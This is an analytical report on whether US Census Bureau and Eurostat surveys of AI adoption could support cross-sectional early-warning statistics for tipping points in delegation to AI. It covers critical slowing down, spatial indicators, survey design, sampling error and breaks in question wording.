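# Data on AI adoption by firms, regions and countries, and whether they could support cross-sectional early-warning statistics

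## What would a cross-sectional warning statistic need from data on AI use?

Data on AI adoption record who uses AI, where, and sometimes for what. Statistical offices collect them by surveying businesses, AI developers derive them from their own products' usage logs, and researchers build them from company records or from estimates of which jobs AI could do. The usual figure is an adoption rate, the share of firms or people in a unit who report or show any use of AI in a stated period. A unit is whatever is being compared, such as a firm, a US state or a country. Each round of data collection is called a wave.

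Most users of data on AI adoption want to know how fast the technology is spreading, but the data might also show that a society is close to an abrupt change in how much work and how many decisions people hand over to machines. Ecologists have looked for statistics that change before a clear lake turns turbid or a grassland turns to desert. Some of these statistics, called cross-sectional indicators, compare many places at one time, so they do not need a long history. Whether such an indicator could work for AI depends on what the data measure and on whether there is any abrupt change to warn of.

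### Reasons for wanting a warning

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well at present because people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labour and thought. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and a firm needs staff. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply weakens this dependence. A firm that insists on close human oversight of investments and supply chains then loses ground to a rival that leaves them to AI, and states face similar pressure from other states.

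Each handover may be small and sensible for whoever makes it, but losses in one area can spread to others, for instance when firms that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that these steps together could become effectively irreversible, and that healthy economic growth could hide this as it happens. They therefore call for new measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and early-warning indicators for feedback loops between areas of society. Their paper lists tipping points as an open research question.

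*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this argument, along with a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress in AI. A more direct difficulty for a warning statistic is that influence could erode through many small steps without any abrupt change. If delegation rises smoothly as AI gets cheaper and more capable, there is no threshold for a statistic to detect, however serious the loss of influence. A tipping point in delegation is a hypothesis, and the case for worrying about disempowerment does not depend on it.

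### Critical slowing down

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions causes a large shift, because a feedback takes over. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a point, because the forces that return them to their normal state weaken towards zero. This effect, called critical slowing down, typically begins well before the threshold in models.

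One equation captures the idea:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the system's distance from its normal level in period t, and a is the share of that distance that remains one period later. The noise is a new random disturbance in each period. After five periods, about 3% of a disturbance remains if a = 0.5, and 59% remains if a = 0.9. Near a tipping point a approaches 1, and disturbances hardly fade.

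Slow recovery also makes the fluctuations larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have died away. Multiplying x by a multiplies its variance by a², and the noise adds its own variance on top. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V must satisfy V = a²V + noise variance, which gives:

V = noise variance / (1 − a²)

For a = 0.5, the variance is 1/0.75, or 1.33 times the noise variance. For a = 0.9, it is 1/0.19, or 5.26 times. The variance has nearly quadrupled although the disturbances are no bigger. It would also rise if a stayed at 0.5 and the disturbances grew, so a rise in variance is an ambiguous warning. An estimate of a itself avoids this ambiguity.

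Even a correct reading of slow recovery does not show how large the coming change will be. Scheffer and colleagues note that the same signals tend to appear before thresholds where the system changes quickly but without a catastrophic jump. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) make the same point in the title of *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*.

### Tipping points in models of delegation

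Two theoretical papers from 2026 show how handing work to AI could have a tipping point. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a person who delegates a fraction of many similar tasks to AI. The person's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. If the fraction is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the person instead delegates more whenever the AI does better work, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

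A boundary separates the starting points that lead to dependence from those that don't. With the paper's default settings, where AI skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a person whose own skill is 0.5 is on the boundary if they start out delegating one third of tasks, and ends up dependent if they start just over that. Better AI moves the boundary so that more starting points lead to dependence.

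Critical slowing down follows from the model's equation for delegation. Near the full-skill state, a small amount of delegation decays at a rate of κ(1 − AI skill)², where κ is the speed at which people adjust. With κ at its default of 3, the rate falls from 0.75 when AI skill is 0.5 to 0.03 when AI skill is 0.9. Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to human behaviour.

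Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, build a similar model that adds peer pressure, and they give numbers for it. In their simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. Slow recovery would give only a partial warning of this collapse. In the underlying equations, small amounts of delegation fade at a rate proportional to 1 minus AI capability, so recovery stops only when AI capability is 1. At 0.85, recovery still runs at 30% of its speed at 0.5. The simulated collapse comes early because random fluctuations push individuals across the boundary before AI capability reaches the threshold in the equations.

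The evidence behind those numbers is thin. Park and colleagues fit a forgetting rate to a single observed decline in each of four fields, including aviation and endoscopy, and they acknowledge that this leaves no degrees of freedom to test the model. Their larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with each country's rate of internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Internet access is a very poor measure of how much thinking pupils hand over to a machine, so a good fit to the scores is weak support for a threshold in AI use.

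### From one long series to many units

Estimating *a* from a single history takes a long, regular series. *Spatial correlation as leading indicator of catastrophic shifts* (Dakos, van Nes and colleagues, 2009) calls this a major drawback, because by the time the series is long enough it may be too late to act. Data on the use of recent AI systems go back only a few years. Ten quarterly figures for one country give nine pairs of successive values, while two waves of data on fifty states give fifty. If the states behave like fifty separate runs of the same process, the spread between them on one date can replace the spread of one state over time.

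Dakos and colleagues tested this substitution of space for time in simulated ecosystems of 50 by 50 cells. They compared one snapshot of all 2,500 cells with 100 successive readings from 25 of them, so both methods used the same amount of data. In a model of lake vegetation with strong exchange between neighbouring cells, the similarity of neighbours rose steadily as the lake approached its threshold. Its rank correlation with the environmental pressure was 0.83, against 0.26 for the time-based measure. With weak exchange, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.31, because comparing neighbours helps only where they influence one another.

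The literature contains four main candidates for a cross-sectional warning statistic. In the formulas below, N is the number of units, xᵢ is the value for unit i, and x̄ is the average over all units.

- Variance between units is s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1). Slower recovery should raise it.
- Skewness is [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)³ / N] / s³, and it measures how lopsided the distribution is. It changes because a system near a threshold lingers on the side where the alternative state lies.
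- Moran's I measures whether neighbours resemble each other. It is (N/W) · ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)², where wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, and W is the sum of these weights. It should rise.
- The lag-one coefficient pooled across units is Σdᵢ(t)·dᵢ(t+1) / Σdᵢ(t)², where dᵢ(t) is unit i's distance from the average in wave t. It estimates a, and should move towards 1. Since it is the slope from regressing current deviations from a common level on earlier ones, it is also a convergence coefficient.

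Variance and skewness do not depend on where the units are. Suppose four states in a row have adoption rates of 10, 12, 18 and 20%. Moran's I, counting each neighbouring pair in both directions, is 0.41. If the same four rates are rearranged as 10, 20, 12 and 18%, the variance and skewness stay the same, but Moran's I falls to −0.96.

In a 2009 model that Dakos and colleagues credit to Guttal and Jayaprakash, variance rose and skewness peaked before an overused resource collapsed. *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* (Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues, 2014) later gathered the spatial indicators and tested them on three simulated landscapes. Two of its results complicate simple expectations about these indicators in ways that matter for AI. Skewness can rise and then fall when a system moves from a low state to a high one, as delegation would. And in a landscape where the data recorded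 only whether vegetation was present, variance fell just before the collapse, even after the cells were grouped into blocks and the vegetated ones counted. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI and then publishes a rate for each state groups yes-or-no answers in much the same way.

All of this work assumes that the units are comparable and respond alike. In the models, every cell follows the same equation, and Kéfi and colleagues assume a single driver that changes steadily, stable surroundings and weak random disturbance. Cells may differ in fertility or growth rate, and Dakos and colleagues found that such differences even improved their indicator, but the pattern of differences must not change over time. When they strengthened the links between cells or widened the differences, spatial correlation rose even though the system was no closer to a threshold.

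Permanent differences between units distort the pooled coefficient especially strongly. If a = 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, each unit's fluctuations have a variance of 1.33. If lasting differences between units add a variance of 4, the coefficient rises from 0.5 to (4 + 0.67) / (4 + 1.33), or 0.875. Units that recover quickly then appear to recover slowly, merely because some of them, such as a state full of software firms, stay above average in every wave. Measuring each unit against its own past average removes most of the distortion, but only with data on the same units over many waves.

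Spatial warnings have still had few tests outside simulations. In 2014 Kéfi and colleagues wrote that the field lacked empirical tests of them. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* has since reported support from several studies of drylands. Firms and states are much less alike than patches of shrubland, and they can become more different from one another for ordinary commercial reasons.

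### Adoption, delegation and the choice of data

An adoption rate counts users but doesn't measure delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system with little human input during the work. A company whose clerks use a chatbot to polish letters counts the same as one whose AI software sets prices unattended. If 60 of 100 firms use AI and the average share of tasks they delegate rises from 5% to 30%, delegation grows sixfold while the adoption rate stays at 60%.

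Delegation is harder to count, partly because it comes in degrees. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat it as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task, and they separate how much autonomy the receiving system has from how closely anyone monitors it. Whether someone can undo the result also matters, because drafting an email and completing a financial trade have very different consequences. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction in economics between formal and real authority, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the right to sign off. A survey question about who makes the final decision would miss that authority.

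The design of a source matters as much as its questions. A panel follows the same units over several waves, so a researcher can see whether a firm that jumped ahead of the others in March has fallen back by June. A repeated cross-section draws new respondents in each wave, so it can show how the average for Ohio or for Spanish retailers has moved, but not how any one firm recovered from a disturbance. Researchers can still follow states and countries over time in such data, but the rates carry new sampling error in every wave.

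A source that could support a warning about delegation would need six things:

1. Many comparable units. Skewness is especially demanding, because it cubes each deviation and a single unusual unit can dominate the result.
2. Small sampling error, meaning little difference between an estimate and the true value through observing only some members of a unit. This error adds a spread of its own to the differences between units.
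3. Frequent waves. If a rose from 0.5 to 0.7 per month, quarterly data would show a rise from 0.13 to 0.34. In annual data the change would be from almost zero to 0.01, which no survey could detect.
4. Stable questions. Dakos and colleagues point out that generic warning signals show only relative changes in resilience and give no absolute distance to the threshold. A single value therefore means little, and new wording between waves breaks the comparison.
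5. The same units followed over time, for long enough to separate slow recovery from permanent differences.
6. A measure of delegation itself. Huang and Vishnoi propose estimating it as the fraction of tasks that people hand to AI, which requires records of individual tasks, including those that people did without AI.

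## What do the US Census Bureau's business surveys measure, and for how many units?

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). BTOS gives the rate of AI use for each state within weeks of asking the question, so it offers many units and frequent waves. Its weaknesses are sampling error, changes in question wording, the short time each firm spends in the sample, and a core question that covers AI use but not delegation to AI.

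### The rotating sample

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, drawn each year from the Bureau's register. The Bureau sorts the register by state and industry and samples the same percentage from nearly every combination, so the number of questionnaires a state receives is roughly proportional to its number of businesses. The survey excludes farms, railways, religious organizations and public administration. Until September 2023, it also excluded businesses with more than one location.

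The Bureau then splits the 1.2 million businesses into six panels of about 200,000, balanced by industry, location and payroll. One panel gets the questionnaire in each two-week wave, so each panel gets it every 12 weeks. After a year the Bureau replaces the whole sample, and businesses that leave stay out for at least a year. A firm therefore gets four or five questionnaires in all, as Allen (2026) points out in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Bureau normally publishes results a few days after a wave closes. It also lets researchers use firm-level records in secure federal data centres, according to Boettcher (2024) in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*.

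The published rates are a repeated cross-section in which each wave surveys entirely different firms from the one before, and the same firms return every sixth wave. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table by the healthcare data consultancy Kent Applied, shows a likely effect of this rotation. Among health care and social assistance businesses, AI use was 18.1% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025, 18.6% in the two weeks to 8 February 2026 and 20.2% in the two weeks to 3 May 2026. In adjacent waves it was between 21.4% and 23.7%. The three low waves are 12 weeks apart, so the same rotation group answered all of them, and that group most likely contained fewer AI users than the other five.

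This schedule would distort an estimate of how slowly units recover. If a researcher compares each state with itself 12 weeks earlier, the same firms supply both figures, and their peculiarities make the state appear to recover slowly. Comparing adjacent waves causes the opposite error. Each wave has different firms and a new sampling error, so a state whose figure was high by chance falls back in the next wave and appears to recover quickly.

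### Published units

The Bureau publishes rates for the whole country and for the breakdowns below. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) lists most of these breakdowns, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data* (2022) adds the breakdown by state and sector combined.

| Breakdown | Units | Businesses left out |
|---|---|---|
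| States, with Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico | 52 | Those operating in more than one state |
| Largest metropolitan areas | 25 | Those operating in more than one area |
| Industry sectors | 19 | Those operating in more than one sector |
| Subsectors | Several dozen | |
| Size classes by number of employees | 7 | |
| Sector by size class | Up to 133 | |
| State by sector | Up to 988 | |

A business with branches in several states counts once in the national rate and in no state's rate. The state figures therefore exclude chains, large banks and many other big employers. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms and have 56.2% of the jobs. If a national retailer let an AI system set its prices, no state's adoption rate would change, even where the retailer was the largest private employer.

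The Bureau withholds an estimate if its relative standard error (the standard error divided by the estimate) is above 50%. This rule is lenient enough to allow a rate of 20% with a standard error of 9 percentage points, which has a 90% confidence interval of about 5% to 35%. In a simple random sample of n firms with a rate of p, the relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(pn)), so the Bureau would publish the estimate if n is at least 4(1 − p)/p. This minimum is 16 respondents for a rate of 20%, 36 for a rate of 10% and 76 for a rate of 5%.

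The rule therefore removes low rates first. The 988 combinations of state and sector would average about 20 respondents each in a wave, and those that remained would tend to have high adoption. As adoption grew, more of the low-adoption combinations would pass the test, which would change the variance and skewness of the remaining set whether or not any state or sector was recovering more slowly.

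The Bureau divides the sample into ten parts, recalculates the estimate with each part left out in turn, and derives the standard error from the spread of the ten results. Because there are only ten parts, the standard error is itself uncertain by roughly a quarter. The methodology gives no standard errors for individual states. An average state would have about 385 of the roughly 20,000 responses in a wave, which implies a standard error of at least 2 percentage points for a rate of 20%.

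### Response to the survey

Between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, the Bureau added an AI supplement to the survey, with questions about the business functions and tasks in which firms use AI. It put these questions to all six rotation groups and pooled the answers, so the estimates use the whole year's sample. Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10%, or approximately 117,000 businesses.

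The response rate of 10% is well below the minimum of 30% that the U.S. Census Bureau expected in its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024). Answering is voluntary, and the supplement was long. In its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), the Bureau estimated that it would take 20 minutes, compared with about nine for the ordinary questionnaire. Some of the apparent refusals are also businesses that never received the invitation, because the Bureau counts a firm as active unless it has evidence otherwise.

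The Bureau corrects for non-response by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the missing firms. It adjusts first within each state and then within each sector, using the same three size classes both times. If one in twelve of Ohio's smallest businesses responds, each response counts for about twelve businesses.

These weights can't correct for a difference in response rates between AI users and non-users of the same size in the same state and sector. If 15% of businesses use AI, and 12% of users answer the survey but only 9.6% of non-users do, the overall response rate is 10% and the survey gives an adoption rate of 18% instead of 15%. If users were less likely to answer than non-users, the survey's adoption rate would be too low.

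A bias distorts comparisons between places mainly when it varies from place to place. If the true rate were 15% in every state, but users were more likely to respond in half of them, to the extent just described, the published rates would be 15% in half the states and 18% in the rest. The standard deviation between states would be 1.5 points without any real difference. The Bureau's standard errors would not reflect this because they measure only sampling variability, and according to the Bureau's methodology, the weights do not correct for bias specific to one sector within one state. Such a bias would arise if software firms responded readily in Washington State but rarely in Texas.

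Allen found that 10 to 11% of respondents in the last four waves of 2025 didn't know whether their firm used AI. The Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates percentages, so a published rate of 18% would be about 20% if the Bureau counted only firms that answered yes or no.

### Three wordings of one question

From September 2023 the survey asked about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" On 17 November 2025 the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes both versions and a third, introduced on 19 October 2026, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that the older name was AI. The Bureau made this change because a September 2026 executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal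 government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

| Period of collection | Key phrase | National rate at start and end |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | AI in "producing goods or services" | 3.7% to about 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | AI in "any of its business functions" | 17.3% to 24.6% |
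| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The early figures come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the later ones from Kent Applied.

The wording change in November 2025 nearly doubled the national rate. A government shutdown had stopped collection from 6 October to 16 November, which left a gap of three waves before the change, so no wave used both wordings.

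No single correction factor can join the two series. Allen compares five industries across the break. The rate rose by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing, which implies increases from about 23% to 33% and from about 5% to 12%. The gap between the two industries widened from 18 points to 21, while the ratio between them fell from nearly five to less than three. The variance between sectors would therefore have jumped at the break and the relative spread would have shrunk, with no change in what firms were doing.

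The new wording, "any of its business functions," also moved the question further from measuring delegation, because it includes simple tasks such as drafting emails. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the original phrase was meant to separate production from such tasks.

Nothing in the national figures suggests that the third wording lowered the measured rate. The rate slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first wave that used the new wording, but a fairer test compares each rotation group with its own previous turn, 12 weeks earlier. On that basis, the rate rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two waves so far, compared with rises of between 0.2 and 2.4 points under the second wording within the 2025–26 sample. Two waves are too few to show whether the change affected the figures for single states or sectors. The Bureau also changed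 the examples, from techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition to uses such as data analysis and customer service, which could affect industries differently.

The changes leave little continuous data on any one firm. The Bureau replaced its sample at the end of July 2026, 36 weeks after introducing the second wording, so a business in the 2025–26 sample could answer questions with that wording at most three times. That is too few to distinguish a firm's lasting traits from slow recovery.

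### Adoption rates by size and sector

The latest national rate, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%, counting every firm equally. An employment-weighted rate gives the share of employees whose firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports both rates for the supplement, 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment.

The firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates differ because large firms use AI more. Willison's averages over the six waves to early October 2026 put adoption at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 33.5% among those with 100 to 249. Adoption was lowest among firms with five to nine employees, at 21.1%, and slightly higher among those with fewer than five, at 23.3%. The employment-weighted rate depends heavily on a small number of respondents. By Allen's count, firms with at least 250 employees made up 2.2% of responses in late 2025,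 or about 440 in a wave, and many of those firms would not be counted in any state's rate.

Adoption differs more widely still between sectors. In the wave the Bureau collected up to 3 May 2026, 39.7% of information businesses and 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, against about 14% in retail. In the supplement, very large firms in information, finance and professional services had the highest rates, at 50 to 60%. A state's adoption rate therefore depends a good deal on which industries it has. This creates lasting differences between states, and such differences make units look slow to recover.

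Changes over time are much harder to detect than these differences in level. Bureau staff found a statistically significant increase between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but not among smaller firms. In the information and finance sectors, growth over the same period was too small to be statistically significant. Critical slowing down concerns the fluctuations around such growth, which are smaller and therefore harder to detect.

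Firms that answer yes also differ widely in how much they use AI. Of the firms that reported using AI in the supplement, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers used AI in 23% of firms, but 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some respondents evidently did not count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business. The supplement also asked whether AI replaces or assists with tasks, so it comes closer to measuring delegation than the core question does.

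The Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, found in November 2025 that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes much of the gap between this figure and the 18% in BTOS to the Atlanta survey's weighting towards large firms. But the supplement's employment-weighted rate of 32% is less than a quarter of the way from 18% to 78%, which suggests that weighting explains only part of the gap and that Allen's other explanations matter more. Executives may know more about AI in their firms than the people who answer the Census Bureau's survey, or feel pressure to report it, and respondents used to the older BTOS question may still think that only substantial use counts.

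### Expected and actual use

BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Highfill and Samuels's July 2026 working paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compares the answers with later rates of AI use. Adoption at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the expected rate. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, where both economists work, puts the average error at less than 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

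An error of 2 percentage points is hard to interpret without knowing the level of use at the time. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports from the paper that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Under 4% of firms were using AI then, so this large relative error was only about half a percentage point. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still expected less growth than occurred.

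AI use has since grown faster than firms expected again. In the waves from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. At the start of November 2026, 25.0% were using it, although by then the Bureau had drawn a new sample and changed the wording.

The national rates of expected and actual AI use can match closely even if individual firms predict badly, because firms that planned to adopt AI and didn't can cancel out firms that adopted it without planning to. The difference between the two rates could still help someone looking for slow recovery. It would measure the surprise in each state, and later waves would show how long the surprise lasted. Sampling error is again the obstacle. In an average state, each rate has a standard error of at least 2 percentage points, so the difference between them has a standard error of nearly 3, which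 is larger than the typical national surprise.

### The Annual Business Survey

The Census Bureau asks about AI in two other surveys, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey and the Annual Business Survey, according to *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026). The Annual Business Survey has supplied the larger sample. Its 2018 edition covered 850,000 firms, about seven times as many as answered the BTOS supplement. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used that edition to study five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. It found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five, or just over 18% when weighted by employment.

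BTOS began in 2023 with a rate of 3.7%, lower than the Annual Business Survey's rate from five years earlier. AI use is very unlikely to have fallen over that period. The Annual Business Survey listed particular technologies, including driverless warehouse vehicles, which few managers would think of if asked about AI in general, so the two rates can't form one series.

The larger sample would suit a comparison of many small units, such as industries within states, on a single date. But annual waves are too far apart to show recovery that takes weeks or months. The survey has also become smaller, and the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) planned on 230,000 respondents for the current version.

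Its questions can be more detailed than those in BTOS. The 2019 edition asked firms why they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018, and automating workers' tasks was among the most common reasons. TechInformed reports that Highfill and Samuels compared these motives with later production data and found no statistically significant relative decline in labour's contribution to growth in industries where firms wanted to automate labour. An intention to automate work is therefore weak evidence that the work was automated, at least for the AI of that period and at the level of whole industries.

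### Changes proposed in September 2026

Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes the Bureau's proposal to repeat the BTOS supplement with small changes and to move three AI questions into the core survey. The questions cover generative AI, AI's effect on a firm's total number of employees, and its effect on new employees. The last of these is new. Only firms that report using AI would see the three questions. The Bureau is also considering publishing supplement results more than once a year but less often than every two weeks, and it wants to add a core question on business uncertainty.

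More frequent supplement results would help most, because the supplement covers business functions and tasks. The new core questions would give results every two weeks, but from very few respondents in each state. If a quarter of the 385 respondents in an average state use AI, about 96 would see the question on employment. If 2% of them said that AI had reduced their workforce, the estimate would rest on two firms and have a relative standard error of about 70%, so the Bureau would withhold it under its own rule. Pooling all six rotation groups would raise the number of respondents to nearly 600 and lower the relative standard error to below 30%, but would give only one result every 12 weeks.

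## What can Eurostat's enterprise surveys compare across Europe?

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the share of enterprises that use AI in each member state. Each country's figure is based on more responses than the American state rates are, and firms report which technologies on a list they use instead of answering a single question about AI. But the survey runs at most once a year, and only the 27 member states reliably appear in each wave.

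### How national offices collect the data

The survey covers firms' use of information and communication technologies (ICT) in general. Each year Eurostat (2025) supplies a model questionnaire, and the national statistical offices put it to enterprises and send back totals. In 2025 they surveyed 157,000 of the EU's 1.53 million enterprises with at least ten employees and self-employed people, about one in ten, with an average of 5,800 per country.

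The offices generally draw a random sample within each combination of industry and size class. In Poland, the 2024 sample contained 19,996 firms, including every firm with at least 250 employees (Regional Statistical Office in Szczecin, 2025). Firms are required to answer and receive up to five automatic reminders, and 68.2% responded. If AI users and non-users differ in their willingness to answer, this can therefore distort the Polish figure much less than the results of the Census Bureau's voluntary AI supplement.

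The standard error should not exceed 2 percentage points for a national rate or 5 points for a rate in an industry or size class. These limits are loose. For a rate of 20%, a simple random sample of 400 firms would meet the national limit, and one of 64 would meet the limit for subgroups. Large countries' estimates are far more precise than the limits require. Poland had 13,543 usable responses, and in a simple random sample of that size, a rate of 8.4% would have a standard error of about 0.24 points.

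The survey leaves out farming, mining, finance, public administration, education, health care and the arts. Covering firms with fewer than ten people is optional. Leaving out finance matters most for measuring AI adoption, because finance has one of the highest adoption rates in the American data.

Published AI rates count every enterprise equally, and 83% of the enterprises covered are small, with fewer than 50 people. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 6% of small enterprises used AI in 2021, compared with 13% of medium and 28% of large ones. Small enterprises therefore made up about two thirds of the EU enterprises counted as using AI, even though they were the least likely to use it.

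Countries also differ in what they count as one enterprise. Eurostat's *European businesses statistics compilers' manual for ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises* (2023) defines an enterprise as an organisation with some autonomy, which may consist of several legally separate companies. If one of these companies uses AI, the whole enterprise counts as a user. Poland surveys each legally separate company. If one company in a group of ten uses AI, the group would count as one user out of one under Eurostat's rule and one out of ten under Poland's. The effect on a national rate is probably small, because at most about 5% of enterprises contain more than one company, but those enterprises tend to be large.

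Differences in survey timing are a more serious problem while adoption is growing fast. Finland's figures describe the spring, while ELSTAT, the Greek statistical office, gives a reference period of 1 January to 15 September for its 2025 survey. The EU rate rose by 6.5 percentage points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, or about half a point a month. If one country's firms answered four months later than the rest, its rate would be about 2 points higher for that reason alone, as much as the largest standard error allowed for a national rate.

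### What counts as using AI

An enterprise counts as an AI user if it uses at least one technology on a list. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1883* (2024) sets out eight for the 2025 survey:

- analysis of written language, such as text mining
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or program code
- generation of pictures, video or sound
- recognition of objects or people in images
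- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or assistance with decisions
- machines that move by deciding for themselves, such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous drones.

The 2021 list had seven items. It left out the generation of pictures, video or sound, and its item on generating language did not mention program code. A firm that used AI only to make pictures for advertisements would have counted as a non-user in 2021 and a user in 2025. Probably few firms use image generators and nothing else on the list, so this break is likely to be much smaller than the one in the American series in November 2025.

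Asking about named technologies relies less on a respondent's own idea of what AI is, but some ambiguity remains. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium of the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that many products now contain AI or are advertised as containing it, and that it is hard to tell AI from ordinary background automation. It also describes a conflict between covering new developments and keeping a time series intact. A firm can become an AI user because its supplier adds a text generator to its office software. If the same supplier serves all of Europe, adoption rates could rise in many countries at once, which would look like neighbouring countries influencing each other.

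The item on workflows and decisions, which 3% of enterprises reported in 2021, comes closest to measuring delegation. But it covers both software that pays invoices unattended and forecasts that managers consult before deciding themselves.

In separate questions, firms that use AI report what they use it for, such as marketing, logistics, accounting or management. The list of purposes has also changed. Human resources was a separate purpose in 2021, when 8% of AI users reported it, but by 2025 it was only an example under business administration. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) made the whole set of purposes optional for national statistical offices in the 2026 survey, so fewer countries may collect this data.

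Eurobarometer, a separate European survey, covers more directly who makes decisions. In its October 2026 results, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% of small, medium and mid-sized firms used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems that help to organise and monitor work. Only 2% fully automated decisions. The 42% can't extend Eurostat's series, since some algorithmic management involves no AI, but the results show that adoption can be far more common than full delegation of decisions.

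### Rates from 2021 to 2026

Eurostat has AI adoption rates for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2022 survey covered robotics, ICT security and other topics instead, because Eurostat rotates some questions to limit the burden on firms. Its database also has a different AI indicator, which combines four items, according to the data service AllThatStats: customer chatbots, machine learning on big data, language processing on big data, and service robots. That indicator can't be used to extend the main series, because the main series covers a longer list of technologies.

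| Survey year | EU | Denmark | Finland | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 13.5% | about 27.5% | about 24.3% | about 3.1% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 42.0% | 37.8% | 5.2% |

Among EU countries, Denmark had the highest rate of AI use by enterprises and Romania the lowest in 2021, 2023 and 2025. CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023* gives the highest and lowest rates for 2023 and places Luxembourg third at 14.4%. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives those for 2025, with Sweden third at 35% and Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%) just above Romania. The country figures for 2024 can be calculated from the yearly changes in Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025) and EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

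The EU adoption rate barely changed between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 5.4 points in 2024 and 6.5 points in 2025. Much of the growth came from tools that work with language. The share of enterprises using text analysis rose from 2% in 2021 to 6.9% in 2024 and 11.8% in 2025, while the share using text and speech generation rose from 1% in 2021 to 5.4% in 2024. The typical new user was therefore using AI for different tasks from the typical user of 2021.

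Between 2023 and 2025, the gap in AI adoption between Danish and Romanian firms grew from 13.7 to 36.8 percentage points, while the ratio of their adoption rates fell from about 10:1 to 8:1. The ordinary spread of a technology could produce both changes.

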